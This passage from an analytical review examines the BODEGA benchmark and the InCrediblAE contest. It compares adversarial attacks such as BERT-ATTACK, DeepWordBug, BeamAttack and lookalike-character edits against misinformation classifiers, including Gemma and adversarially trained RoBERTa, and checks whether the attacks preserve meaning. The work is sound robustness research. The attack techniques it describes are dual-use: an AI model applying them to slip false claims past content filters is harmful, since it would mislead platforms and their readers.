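The following results are averages over BODEGA's four victim classifiers, for untargeted attacks:

| Attack and task | Confusion | Semantic | Character | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug, hyperpartisan news | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| BERT-ATTACK, rumours | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| SCPN, hyperpartisan news | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

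DeepWordBug and BERT-ATTACK both score 0.25 here. DeepWordBug changed the label of a third of the news articles by altering less than 1% of their characters on average. BERT-ATTACK changed the label of nearly two-thirds of the rumour threads, but their BLEURT scores suggest that much of the meaning was lost. The first result should worry a platform that filters news, because the altered articles probably still read almost exactly as before. The second is worrying if many of the altered threads still spread the same rumour, but the average score doesn't show how many do. Przybyła and colleagues advise caution about the rumour results because the semantic score is less reliable on Twitter language.

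The BODEGA score is easy to confuse with the success rate. The BODEGA paper reports in its discussion that DeepWordBug succeeds in 25% of cases on hyperpartisan news, but the results table gives 33%. The 25% figure seems to be the BODEGA score.

BODEGA multiplies the scores instead of setting a minimum similarity, so two rewrites with a semantic score of 0.4 count as much as one with a score of 0.8 if their character scores are equal. This trade-off is reasonable if the semantic score measures something that comes in degrees, like fluency. It is less reasonable for a false claim, because a rewrite either still makes the claim or doesn't, and two rewrites that have lost it are useless to someone who wanted to spread it.

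Which attack looks best can also depend on the score. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, BeamAttack usually changes the most labels, while DeepWordBug always has the highest character score. OpenFact, which had the highest average BODEGA score in the InCrediblAE contest, has the best BODEGA scores against BERT and RoBERTa. The paper's claim that BeamAttack outperforms every other method on BERT therefore seems to fit its success rate better than its BODEGA score.

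An evaluator who has the individual scores could reduce some of this ambiguity by reporting, along with the average, the share of texts with both a changed label and a semantic score of at least 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. This brings back the thresholds that BODEGA was designed to avoid, but readers could see the effect of each one.

### The penalty for paraphrasing

SCPN, the attacker that paraphrases whole sentences, changed 82% of the labels on hyperpartisan news but scored 0.00 overall. Its character score of 0.02 is surprisingly low, since even two unrelated English texts of equal length usually share more than 2% of their characters when lined up. SCPN was built for sentences, so it probably returned something very short in place of each article. If so, a score near zero is fair. Even without the character score, the semantic score of 0.09 would have reduced the total to about 0.07.

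The results on shorter texts are harder to defend. On propaganda, SCPN's three scores were 0.54, 0.38 and 0.48, and its total was 0.11. Leaving out the character score would raise the total to 0.21 on propaganda, and from 0.07 to about 0.20 on fact checking. Those totals would still be poor, but much of the remaining penalty is for using different words, which paraphrasing requires.

Good paraphrases lose points too. In the study that introduced TREPAT, Przybyła and colleagues give the sentence "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent." A small language model rephrased it as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease." Most readers would accept this as the same statement. But the change takes 28 edits, and the original has 69 characters, so the character score is about 0.59. Even with a perfect semantic score, the rewrite couldn't score higher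 than that, well below the 0.81 for replacing "Despite" with "Given".

The penalty makes more sense for finding small changes that expose a weakness in the classifier than for measuring risk to a platform. Someone spreading a false story usually doesn't need to preserve its exact wording, and readers who never saw the original can't notice the changes. As language models make it easier to rewrite whole sentences, a benchmark that favours small edits may understate what attackers can do.

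### A one-digit change that makes a claim false

The character score can also be far too high when a small edit changes a text's meaning. One of BODEGA's fact-checking texts pairs the claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is an American 1986 film with a Wikipedia passage that gives the same year. BERT-ATTACK changed "1986" to "1987" in the claim, and the BiLSTM classifier changed its label.

This edit replaces one character out of about 260, counting the evidence, so the character score is above 0.99. The unchanged evidence also helps keep the semantic score high. But the edit makes a true claim false. If the classifier labelled the original correctly, its new label was also correct, and the benchmark would have recorded a successful attack even though the classifier made no mistake.

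The case was among the 20 highest-scoring rewrites in its task. Przybyła and colleagues read the top 20 from each of the four tasks, all produced by BERT-ATTACK against BiLSTM, to check whether high-scoring rewrites preserved the original meaning. They found large changes of meaning in 14 of the 80, including eight in rumours, five in fact checking, one in news articles and none in propaganda.

These rewrites had the highest scores, so the share with a changed meaning is probably larger among the rest. The InCrediblAE contest used the same score, and human judges later ranked the entries in almost the reverse order. In their overview, Przybyła and colleagues suggest that changes such as 1990 to 1991 may partly explain the difference.

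A fixed similarity threshold wouldn't solve the problem either, because a rewrite that changes one digit would pass almost any threshold, while the paraphrase about food prices might fail.

### Would weighting the parts help?

Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the original label still applies to a rewrite that is very similar to the original. Without this assumption, people would have to label every rewrite, which would make large automatic comparisons impractical. They also argue that other fields, including machine translation, need to compare meanings too, so BODEGA can adopt better measures as these appear.

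Their main proposal is to weight the parts of the score differently for each type of text, because a small change of wording matters more in a factual claim than in a long article. Setting the weights would first require a study in which people judged which changes were acceptable in each type of text. Przybyła and colleagues point out that the usual method would need such a study too, since someone has to decide on the acceptable limit for each task.

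They don't give a formula for the weighted score. Multiplying a part by a constant wouldn't be enough, because every rewrite in a task would gain or lose by the same factor and the ranking of attacks would stay the same. One option is to raise the parts to different powers:

weighted score = confusion score × (semantic score)^a × (character score)^b.

Setting b to 0 would remove the penalty for paraphrasing, and increasing a would raise the penalty for lost meaning. Researchers could choose a and b for each task so that the scores match people's judgements as closely as possible.

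This might well improve the scores for paraphrases, but it can't fix the 1987 case. Any formula that uses only these parts must give the same score to two successful rewrites with the same semantic and character scores, even if one keeps the claim and the other reverses it. If a and b are high enough to give the changed year a low score, harmless edits with the same semantic and character scores will score just as low. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs a measure that depends on the facts in the claim. One example is the validity-aware attack success rate of Cen and colleagues, which counts a changed label only if the rewrite passes a separate check of its content.

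## Running attacks on classifiers and comparing the results

Once the tasks, goals and score are fixed, evaluators can run every attacker against every victim classifier. For BODEGA, Przybyła and colleagues ran all 256 combinations of four tasks, eight attackers, four victims and two goals (untargeted and targeted).

### The attackers and victims

The attackers come from OpenAttack, an open-source collection of attack programs. Przybyła and colleagues left out programs that need the victim's weights and those that did badly in early trials. The remaining eight make three kinds of edit:

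- **Characters:** DeepWordBug alters a few characters in important words so that the classifier no longer recognises them.
- **Words:** BERT-ATTACK, BAE, Genetic, SememePSO, PWWS and TextFooler replace words. They differ mainly in where they get the replacements (a language model, a thesaurus or a list of related words) and in how long they search.
- **Sentences:** SCPN paraphrases whole sentences.

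The smallest victim, BiLSTM, has about 1 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). It learned only from each task's training texts. BERT and the two Gemma models had already learned from large amounts of general text before Przybyła and colleagues trained them for the tasks.

The BODEGA paper lists BERT at 340 million parameters, which is the size of the large version. The experiments used the base version, which has about 110 million. BERT is still the second smallest model, but Gemma 2B is about 18 times its size, rather than six times as the listed figure suggests.

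The next table gives the victim classifiers' F-scores on unaltered texts. The F-score is the same F1 measure used for the restyled news articles, but here on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows the F-score a classifier would get by labelling every text non-credible, calculated from the share of such texts in each task. This calculation assumes that the F-scores refer to the non-credible class, as is usual.

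| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | Everything "non-credible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Propaganda | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Fact checking | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.49 |

Przybyła and colleagues write that the Gemma models beat BERT on all tasks, but their figures show that Gemma 2B is slightly worse than BERT on propaganda and Gemma 7B is worse on rumours.

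Some of these classifiers are too weak to be worth deploying. On propaganda, BiLSTM scores only 0.03 higher than a program that flags every sentence, and on hyperpartisan news no victim does much better than such a program. An attack on a weak classifier may succeed partly because many of the classifier's scores were already near the threshold. Fact checking is the only task on which three of the victims are highly accurate.

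### Which attacks worked best

These are the BODEGA scores for untargeted attacks, averaged over the four victims:

| Attacker | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Genetic | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| PWWS | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| TextFooler | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| SememePSO | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
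| BAE | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| SCPN | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

BERT-ATTACK scores highest on three tasks, although its lead over Genetic on rumours is too small to mean much. Genetic is slightly ahead on propaganda, but it averages 887 queries per sentence, compared with 76 for BERT-ATTACK.

Two similar programs can get very different results. BAE and BERT-ATTACK both use BERT to suggest replacements, but in propaganda detection BAE changed 21% of the labels and BERT-ATTACK changed 72%. A low score for one program therefore doesn't show that its general approach is weak.

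Przybyła and colleagues conclude that small local edits work better than rephrasing because they give an attacker more candidates to try. In these experiments, SCPN made only about 12 queries per text, while most of the word-replacing programs made dozens or hundreds, so the results partly reflect how many queries each program made. TREPAT, a later program that also starts from paraphrases, did much better when every attacker was limited to 50 queries.

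They also suggest that BERT-ATTACK finds more suitable replacements because its language model takes the surrounding words into account. The semantic scores support this for hyperpartisan news, where BERT-ATTACK averages 0.63 and Genetic and PWWS both average 0.48. On propaganda and fact checking, the three attacks score within 0.04 of each other, and on rumours BERT-ATTACK scores slightly lower than the other two.

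### Are larger models easier to attack?

The summary of the BODEGA paper reports that modern large language models are often more vulnerable than earlier, smaller ones. The 27% figure in that summary comes only from the targeted fact-checking test. The next table shows, for every task and both goals, how much higher or lower the best attacker's score was against each Gemma model than against BERT.

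| Task | Gemma 2B, targeted | Gemma 7B, targeted | Gemma 2B, untargeted | Gemma 7B, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0% | −46% | −8% | −25% |
| Propaganda | +10% | +6% | 0% | −12% |
| Fact checking | +22% | +27% | +8% | +9% |
| Rumours | +5% | +13% | +50% | +5% |

Gemma was more vulnerable than BERT in ten of the 16 comparisons, less vulnerable in four and equal in two. The largest increase was 50%, for untargeted attacks on Gemma 2B with rumours, but it was from a low score (0.20 for BERT and 0.30 for Gemma). The largest decrease was on hyperpartisan news, where the best targeted attack scored 0.57 against BERT and 0.31 against Gemma 7B. On this task, BERT-ATTACK changed 95% of BERT's labels and 55% of Gemma 7B's, and it used three times as many queries against Gemma.

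Size alone can't explain this pattern. BiLSTM, by far the smallest victim, had the highest attack score on every task under both goals. Comparing the two Gemma models is fairer because they share a design and had the same training for the tasks. Gemma 7B was less vulnerable than Gemma 2B in five of the eight tests, and where it was more vulnerable, the difference was at most 0.03.

BERT and Gemma differ in design and training as well as size, and any of these differences could affect robustness. Unlike BERT, Gemma is a generative model, built to continue a text. Przybyła and colleagues adjusted all of BERT's weights, but to save computing power they added a small set of new weights to Gemma and trained only those. They also trained only one copy of each model per task, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

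The result also depends on the attacker. In the targeted fact-checking test, Przybyła and colleagues give these scores for the individual programs:

| Attacker | BERT | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Genetic | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| PWWS | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| TextFooler | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| SememePSO | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| BAE | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| SCPN | 0.09 | 0.11 |

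Five of the eight attackers did worse against Gemma 7B than against BERT, and the average score of all eight fell from 0.27 to 0.24. The 27% increase is in BERT-ATTACK's score. It's reasonable to judge a classifier by the strongest attack, since an adversary can choose which program to run. BERT-ATTACK changed 62% of BERT's labels and 80% of Gemma 7B's, on roughly 200 claims each, so the gap is probably not due to chance. But this gap shows a weakness to one program, and the other attackers' results don't suggest that Gemma is more fragile in general.

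Gemma is much more robust to misspellings than BERT. In the untargeted fact-checking test, DeepWordBug changed 53% of BERT's labels, 9% of Gemma 2B's and 6% of Gemma 7B's. Gemma 7B also had the fewest labels changed on the other three tasks. This robustness matters because misspellings tend to leave the message intact.

The fact-checking result may even partly reflect Gemma's accuracy. Gemma 7B is more accurate than BERT on this task, so when an attack changes a name or year, Gemma may be more likely to change its label correctly, which BODEGA counts as a successful attack. Checking this would require people to read the rewrites that changed Gemma's labels, but the manual analysis in the BODEGA paper covers only BiLSTM.

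Przybyła and colleagues suggest that smaller models may be a better choice where people try to deceive the classifier. Their results give some support for choosing BERT over Gemma for fact checking, at least against word replacement, but favor Gemma for hyperpartisan news.

### The InCrediblAE contest

In the InCrediblAE contest, Przybyła and colleagues tested new attack methods on BODEGA's four tasks and the COVID-19 task. The six teams received the attack sets and code for querying the victim classifiers, and returned their altered texts with the number of queries used. The victims were BiLSTM, BERT and the "surprise" classifier introduced late in the contest, which was RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with extra training to resist attacks.

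The benchmark has 15 untargeted attack scenarios, one for each combination of five tasks and three victim classifiers. The organisers ranked the teams by their average BODEGA score across the scenarios, and ran BERT-ATTACK and DeepWordBug for reference. Including these two, eight attackers each altered 2,231 texts for each of the three classifiers, giving 53,544 results.

The last three columns below are averages over the 15 scenarios, calculated from the organisers' detailed results.

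| Entry | Main kind of edit | BODEGA score | Labels changed | Semantic score | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | words | 0.746 | 94% | 0.83 | not reported |
| TextTrojaners | words | 0.707 | 97% | 0.78 | 4,543 |
| TurQUaz | lookalike characters, split words | 0.486 | 74% | 0.68 | 221 |
| Palöri | words | 0.478 | 84% | 0.58 | 464 |
| *BERT-ATTACK* | words | 0.426 | 72% | 0.62 | 455 |
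| MMU_NLP | words and characters | 0.385 | 63% | 0.63 | 759 |
| SINAI | lookalike characters | 0.351 | 41% | 0.88 | 196 |
| *DeepWordBug* | characters | 0.268 | 35% | 0.76 | 153 |

Four of the six teams beat BERT-ATTACK on average, two of them by a wide margin, but some scores differed greatly between tasks. SINAI came last overall, but it had the highest score on fact checking against both BiLSTM and BERT (0.82), where it changed nearly every label. On rumours, it changed only 10% to 17% of the labels.

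The contest also showed that rumour detection is easier to attack than earlier tests had suggested. In BODEGA's untargeted tests, the best score on rumours was 0.32 against BiLSTM and 0.20 against BERT. OpenFact scored 0.84 and 0.65 on the same texts and the same kinds of victim. The low scores in the first study were therefore largely due to weaker attacks, and a classifier that seems robust today may still be vulnerable to newer ones.

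### Where the gains came from

*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the winning team adjusted BERT-ATTACK, added a second attack program for the texts on which it failed, and then tried other methods of choosing words. Against BERT on the fact-checking task, the team's score rose from 0.54 with ordinary BERT-ATTACK to 0.66 with an extended version backed up by Genetic. It reached 0.74 with a synonym-based method backed up by TextFooler, and 0.80 with CLARE, which can also insert and merge words.

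On hyperpartisan news, OpenFact raised the BODEGA score from BERT-ATTACK's 0.60 to 0.91, mostly because its rewrites scored as closer to the original (a semantic score of 0.92, up from 0.64). BERT-ATTACK had already changed 96% of BERT's labels, so OpenFact could add little by changing all of them. On rumours, OpenFact improved both the share of labels changed (from 44% to 78%) and the semantic score (from 0.43 to 0.86).

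TextTrojaners entered BeamAttack, which works on many partly altered versions of a text at once. The program usually collects about ten successful rewrites and returns the one with the highest BLEURT score (Guzman Piedrahita, Fazla and Krauter, 2024, *TextTrojaners at CheckThat! 2024*). The benchmark's semantic score is also based on BLEURT, so this selection may raise the score without improving the text for a reader. Human judges later ranked OpenFact and TextTrojaners last for preserving the meaning of the fact-checking texts.

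Both teams also tuned their methods to the contest. Lewoniewski and colleagues used only the attack sets, so they chose their methods on the same texts that determined their score. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues chose separate settings for each pair of task and victim after trials on 10 to 50 texts. Such tuning is fair in a contest, and a real adversary would also use whatever works on the text at hand, but the same settings would probably score somewhat lower on new texts.

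Attacks that used language models scored low. Demirok, Mergen and colleagues (2024), in *TurQUaz at CheckThat! 2024*, asked Llama 3 to paraphrase the fact-checking texts. This changed 38% of BERT's labels with two or three queries per text, but the overall score was 0.07 because the paraphrases had semantic and character scores of about 0.4. When they asked for an adversarial example instead, 50% of the labels changed, but the overall score fell to 0.06. The models were small and the instructions simple, so these results are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

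### What the higher scores cost

TextTrojaners used about ten times as many queries as BERT-ATTACK. The count was highest against the surprise victim, at 10,287 queries per text on propaganda and 15,458 on rumours. The average propaganda sentence has 24 words, so the propaganda figure is more than 400 queries per word. In a trial on 30 of these sentences, the widest search took 16,500 queries per sentence, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues settled for a narrower one.

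The attack also takes time. Altering all 400 news articles took about an hour against BiLSTM and 16 hours against the surprise victim.

Lewoniewski and colleagues didn't report how many queries OpenFact made because they had trouble recording them. Without that count, it's unclear whether OpenFact searches better than BeamAttack or just longer. They also didn't run CLARE on hyperpartisan news or rumours because it was too slow.

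However, a higher score doesn't always take more queries. TurQUaz beat BERT-ATTACK with fewer than half as many. On propaganda against BiLSTM, it scored 0.68 with 96 queries per sentence, nearly matching TextTrojaners, which scored 0.70 with 593. But TurQUaz still needed more than 50 queries in 14 of the 15 scenarios, so it would usually exceed the cap in the later TREPAT study.

The published scores also vary a little between runs. For BeamAttack against BERT on propaganda, the organisers report 0.62 with 4,097 queries per text, while the team's own paper gives 0.69 with 1,373. For BERT-ATTACK against the surprise victim on propaganda, Lewoniewski and colleagues got 0.24, compared with the organisers' 0.20. Neither difference would change the leaderboard order, but a gap of a few hundredths in a single scenario is weak evidence that one attacker is better.

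### A classifier trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training means adding altered texts to a classifier's training data, so that it learns to label them like the originals. For each task, the organisers trained RoBERTa on the ordinary training texts. They then used BERT-ATTACK to alter those texts, and trained the model again on the originals and the successful rewrites. For hyperpartisan news, they altered only 6,000 of the 60,235 articles to limit the computing required.

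The next table compares attacks on BERT (first number) with attacks on this RoBERTa (second number).

| Task | BERT-ATTACK | OpenFact | TextTrojaners | TurQUaz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0.43 → 0.20 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.62 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.20 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.60 → 0.38 | 0.91 → 0.83 | 0.85 → 0.67 | 0.46 → 0.28 |
| Rumours | 0.18 → 0.17 | 0.65 → 0.55 | 0.59 → 0.54 | 0.22 → 0.17 |
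| COVID-19 | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.71 → 0.65 | 0.57 → 0.41 |
| Fact checking | 0.53 → 0.56 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.79 → 0.82 | 0.74 → 0.71 |

On propaganda, BERT-ATTACK's score fell by more than half, as it changed 70% of BERT's labels but only 32% of RoBERTa's. OpenFact's score fell by only 0.06, and it still changed 93% of the labels. An evaluator who tested RoBERTa only with BERT-ATTACK, which had supplied its training examples, would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

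On propaganda, the drop in attack scores wasn't limited to the attack used in adversarial training. TurQUaz alters characters and splits words, which BERT-ATTACK doesn't do, yet its score fell as sharply as BERT-ATTACK's. DeepWordBug's fell from 0.28 to 0.13. RoBERTa may be less sensitive to such edits than BERT, whatever its training, possibly because it breaks text into pieces differently and can represent unusual characters that BERT would treat as unknown.

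The organisers didn't test a RoBERTa with ordinary training, so the results don't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of the model. The two victims also differed in other ways, including the number of passes through the training data (five for BERT and two for RoBERTa). A fair test would give two copies of RoBERTa the same amount of training and include the altered texts for only one.

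Several teams reported that RoBERTa was harder to attack. Lewoniewski and colleagues found it the hardest of the three victims, and *Palöri at CheckThat! 2024 Shared Task 6* (He, Song and Massey, 2024) found it more robust on every task except fact checking. These results have the same limitation because the teams attacked the same victims.

Fact checking may be an exception because altered training examples can have the wrong label. Developers normally give an altered text the same label as the original. If BERT-ATTACK changes the year in a true claim, the altered claim may be false but still have the label "credible". A model trained on enough of these examples could learn to ignore the details it's supposed to check. This could explain why BERT-ATTACK scores slightly higher against RoBERTa than against BERT, but a difference between the two models could also explain it.

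Even where attacks still changed the labels, they often needed more queries against RoBERTa than against BERT. Palöri needed 65 queries per propaganda sentence against BERT and 482 against RoBERTa. TurQUaz averaged 214 queries over the five tasks against BERT and 332 against RoBERTa. If a platform limits attempts, the need for extra queries could stop some attacks that succeed in a contest without limits. Fact checking was again different for TextTrojaners, which needed 1,391 queries against BERT and 499 against RoBERTa.

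### Newer classifiers and defences

Later studies with BODEGA have mostly tested new attackers on the same victims. The 2025 paper *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* uses the three victims from the contest. Its summary reports a success rate of over 99%, but its analysis gives 97.16% (6,503 successful rewrites out of 6,693 combinations of text and victim). Przybyła and colleagues tested TREPAT on BiLSTM, BERT and the two Gemma models. Gemma dates from early 2024, so even the newest of these victims is several generations behind current language models.

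Work on newer classifiers uses other datasets and attacks. *CogniDir* (2025) adds malicious comments to news posts to attack detectors that read users' comments along with the post. On Weibo16, a dataset from the Chinese social network Weibo, the F1 score of Qwen2.5-32B fell from 0.831 to 0.282. Qwen2.5-32B has more than four times as many parameters as Gemma 7B, so a larger model can still be vulnerable. But the comparison is weak evidence about rewording attacks, since a comment can add claims or arguments that a synonym can't.

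The paper's own detector, also called CogniDir, trains on malicious comments written by language models. The training keeps shifting towards the kinds of attack the detector currently handles worst, whereas the contest's RoBERTa learned from one program in a single round. Under attack, CogniDir outperformed all the detectors it was compared with. RADAR similarly trains its detector against an adapting attacker, over five rounds.

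Tahmasebi and colleagues also developed AdSent, a defence against articles that a language model has rewritten in a different tone. It was more robust than the detectors they compared it with. They tested it on datasets and types of attack that weren't used in training, which is a more demanding test than repeating the attack a defence was built for.

The results for AdSent and CogniDir can't be compared with the contest's scores because the texts, attacks and measures all differ. To compare these defences with adversarial training on BERT-ATTACK's rewrites, evaluators would need to train them on BODEGA's tasks and run OpenFact's or TextTrojaners' programs against them, with the same query limit for each.

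## Checking with human judges whether the meaning survived

The automatic scores in the InCrediblAE contest depend on BLEURT's estimate of how well each rewrite preserves the original's meaning. People have to compare the rewrites with the originals to check how good that estimate is. Researchers have done this for rewrites from BODEGA, InCrediblAE and TREPAT, but with different samples, questions and judges.

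| | BODEGA | InCrediblAE | TREPAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | the 20 highest-scoring rewrites in each task | 100 random successes per team | a random fifth of the texts on which TREPAT and a rival both succeeded |
| Size | 80 rewrites | 600 rewrites | 350 comparisons |
| Tasks | all four | fact checking only | all four |
| Attackers | BERT-ATTACK | six teams | TREPAT and its best rival |
| Question | How far does the rewrite depart from the original? | Does it keep the meaning, change it or make no sense? | Which of two rewrites keeps the meaning better, and which is more natural? |
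| Judges | the researchers | six organisers, six contestants | two linguists |
| Result | 82.5% kept the meaning | 7% to 99% kept it, depending on the team | TREPAT preferred on meaning in 64% to 75% of decided cases |

### The 80 best rewrites in BODEGA

For the BODEGA paper, Przybyła and colleagues read 80 rewrites that BERT-ATTACK produced in attacks on a BiLSTM classifier. They judged 23 to be synonymous with the original, and found only typographic changes in 13 and grammatical ones in nine. Six had a small change of meaning that was unlikely to affect the label. Another 15 had "local" changes, confined to a few minor sentences of a longer text. The remaining 14 had a large change of meaning, and only these counted as failures, so 66 passed.

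This is a generous standard. One of the local changes turned "east Aleppo" into "south Aleppo" in an article about the Syrian army retaking the city. The article's slant is the same, so its label should still hold, but a fact has changed. Tahmasebi and colleagues would have counted this as a failure, because their expert checked whether any fact in an article had changed. If the small and local changes also count as failures, the pass rate falls to 45 of 80, or 56%. That may be too strict, since some of the local changes could be harmless slips of grammar.

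The sample is also biased towards a good result. BERT-ATTACK changed BiLSTM's label on about 1,400 texts in the four tasks, and the researchers read fewer than 6% of those rewrites, which they chose using the same score they wanted to check. The 82.5% is therefore weak evidence about the other 1,320 or so. The researchers also did the labelling themselves and give no figure for agreement between judges.

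Thirteen of the 14 failures were in the rumour and fact-checking tasks. Przybyła and colleagues explain that the replies in a Twitter thread often drift off topic, so they don't make up for a changed word in the first post.

### The reversed ranking in InCrediblAE

The contest organisers took a random sample of successful rewrites, which better shows what an attack typically produces. All 600 rewrites came from the fact-checking task, with the adversarially trained RoBERTa as the victim. Przybyła and colleagues chose this task because even small edits to a claim can change its label. They instructed judges to treat a changed name, year or location as a change of meaning.

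OpenFact came first on the contest's automatic leaderboard, TextTrojaners second and SINAI last. According to the judges, SINAI kept the meaning in 99% of the sampled rewrites, OpenFact in 11% and TextTrojaners in 7%.

The BODEGA scores for the one task and victim the judges saw put the teams in almost the same order as the full leaderboard, so the reversal isn't explained by the leaderboard covering four other tasks. The last column below multiplies the share of labels changed by the share of successful rewrites that kept the meaning. This calculation uses the organisers' figures, which they didn't combine themselves.

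| Team | BODEGA score | Semantic score | Labels changed | Meaning kept, according to judges | Labels changed × meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU_NLP | 0.51 | 0.78 | 68% | 96% | 0.65 |
| TurQUaz | 0.71 | 0.75 | 100% | 62% | 0.62 |
| SINAI | 0.44 | 0.89 | 50% | 99% | 0.50 |
| Palöri | 0.66 | 0.68 | 100% | 14% | 0.14 |
| OpenFact | 0.80 | 0.82 | 100% | 11% | 0.11 |
| TextTrojaners | 0.82 | 0.84 | 100% | 7% | 0.07 |

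The product estimates how often an attack changed the label and left the message intact. MMU_NLP, fifth on the leaderboard, does best. TextTrojaners has the highest BODEGA score in this scenario, but only about seven of its rewrites per 100 texts would be useful to someone who wanted to spread the original claim. With 100 rewrites per team, TurQUaz's 62% has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points, so TurQUaz and MMU_NLP may perform equally well. The gap between the top three teams and the bottom three is much too large to be due to chance.

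SINAI's rank is less certain. *SINAI at CheckThat! 2024* (Valle-Aguilera, Gutiérrez-Megías and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team's attack changed 92% of RoBERTa's labels on fact checking, compared with 50% in the organisers' results. The two sets of figures agree to within about two percentage points on the other four tasks. A success rate of 92% would raise the product to 0.91 and put SINAI first by a wide margin.

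The two figures may come from different versions of the search. On short texts, SINAI's program first alters one word at a time. If that fails, it makes a second pass and keeps each alteration. The organisers recorded an average of 43 queries per text, about one per word, so the submitted rewrites may have come from the first pass alone. In that case the judges saw only lightly altered texts, and the 99% may not hold for texts in which many characters have changed.

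### Why the word-replacing attacks did so badly

Part of the reversal comes from failed attacks, which lower a BODEGA score but were not shown to the judges. SINAI, for example, failed on half the texts. The larger problem is the semantic score, which averaged 0.84 for TextTrojaners' successful rewrites and 0.78 for MMU_NLP's, although the judges accepted 7% of TextTrojaners' rewrites and 96% of MMU_NLP's.

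OpenFact and TextTrojaners replace words with others that fit the sentence, but in a factual claim, a word that fits may well change the fact. For example, "British" fits as well as "American" in a sentence about where a film was made. The organisers found changed times and locations in OpenFact's rewrites. TextTrojaners' program chooses each replacement using only the context, not the word being replaced. It can also delete words, which left some sentences meaningless.

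SINAI and MMU_NLP did better because they mostly changed characters, and a reader can still recognise the word. TurQUaz also changed characters, but it split words with spaces, and the judges often found the result made no sense.

Word-replacing attacks probably have the most trouble preserving meaning in fact checking, because a claim usually states one fact once and its label depends on that fact. Attackers also keep trying edits until the label changes, and a good fact-checking classifier should change its label when an edit makes a true claim false, as when 1986 became 1987. The search therefore tends to stop at edits that change the claim's meaning. A propaganda classifier seems to react more to style, so a synonym can be enough to change its label.

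OpenFact's 11% is therefore a poor guide to its rewrites of news or propaganda, which nobody has judged. In BODEGA's sample, 39 of the 40 rewrites from those two tasks passed. Eight of the 20 rumour rewrites failed, compared with five of the 20 for fact checking. Rumours may therefore be as bad as fact checking, but the samples are too small to tell which is worse.

The contest also mixed true and false claims. Changing a name usually makes a true claim false, but it often just turns a false claim into another false claim. The organisers don't report results for the two groups separately, so it's unclear how many of the rewrites that kept their meaning were false claims that the classifier labelled credible.

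### How reliable the contest's judges were

One contestant and one organiser judged whether each rewrite kept the original meaning and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The organisers asked contestants to spend about an hour on 100 rewrites, or about 36 seconds on each. When the two judges disagreed, another organiser broke the tie. If all three gave different answers, the most confident judge's answer counted.

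The judges' agreement was 0.52 in Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If both judges used the three answers about as often as they appear in the final labels, they would agree 38% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.52 then means that they agreed on about 70% of the rewrites, and a third judge decided the rest. Their disagreement hardly matters for the gap between 99% and 7%, but it could matter for TurQUaz, whose judges had to decide whether a sentence with split words was still readable.

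Valle-Aguilera and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.59 for the same exercise. They may have averaged the kappas for each pair of judges, while the organisers calculated a single kappa for the whole set.

The overview describes 600 rewrites, but the dataset's page, by CheckThat! Lab, lists 680 final labels: 318 for meaning preserved, 246 for meaning changed and 116 for no sense. Neither source explains the extra 80, which could be additional rewrites or repeated judgements. The kappa on the dataset page, 0.524, rounds to the overview's figure, so the organisers may have calculated it on the larger set. The discrepancy makes little difference to the overall result, since 47% of the 680 labels are "preserved", compared with 48% when the six teams' percentages are averaged.

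The contestants who acted as judges had an interest in the outcome, and they could probably have recognised their own program's work from its split words or odd characters. The overview doesn't say whether they could be given their own team's rewrites to judge. Having an organiser judge every pair, and another settle disputes, would have limited any bias.

It's also unclear whether each pair of judges saw rewrites from more than one team. If a pair judged only one team's rewrites, strict judges would have lowered that team's result. Strictness can vary a lot. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026), four language researchers compared scientific claims with versions reworded by a language model. One saw a change of meaning in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%. Even a difference that large couldn't explain the gap between 7% and 99%.

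A more serious limitation is that the judges saw every difference highlighted. The organisers conclude that lookalike characters can deceive the eye, but their check didn't test this, because the highlighting pointed out each swap. SINAI's 99% shows that people who notice the swaps still accept the meaning as unchanged. Some of SINAI's rewrites may not have contained lookalikes, since Valle-Aguilera and colleagues report that many successes on short texts came from removing punctuation.

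The organisers acknowledge that they didn't test visual appearance, and that readers may refuse to engage with a message that looks distorted. Even a rewrite that fully keeps its meaning can therefore be of little use for spreading a story.

### TREPAT's comparisons

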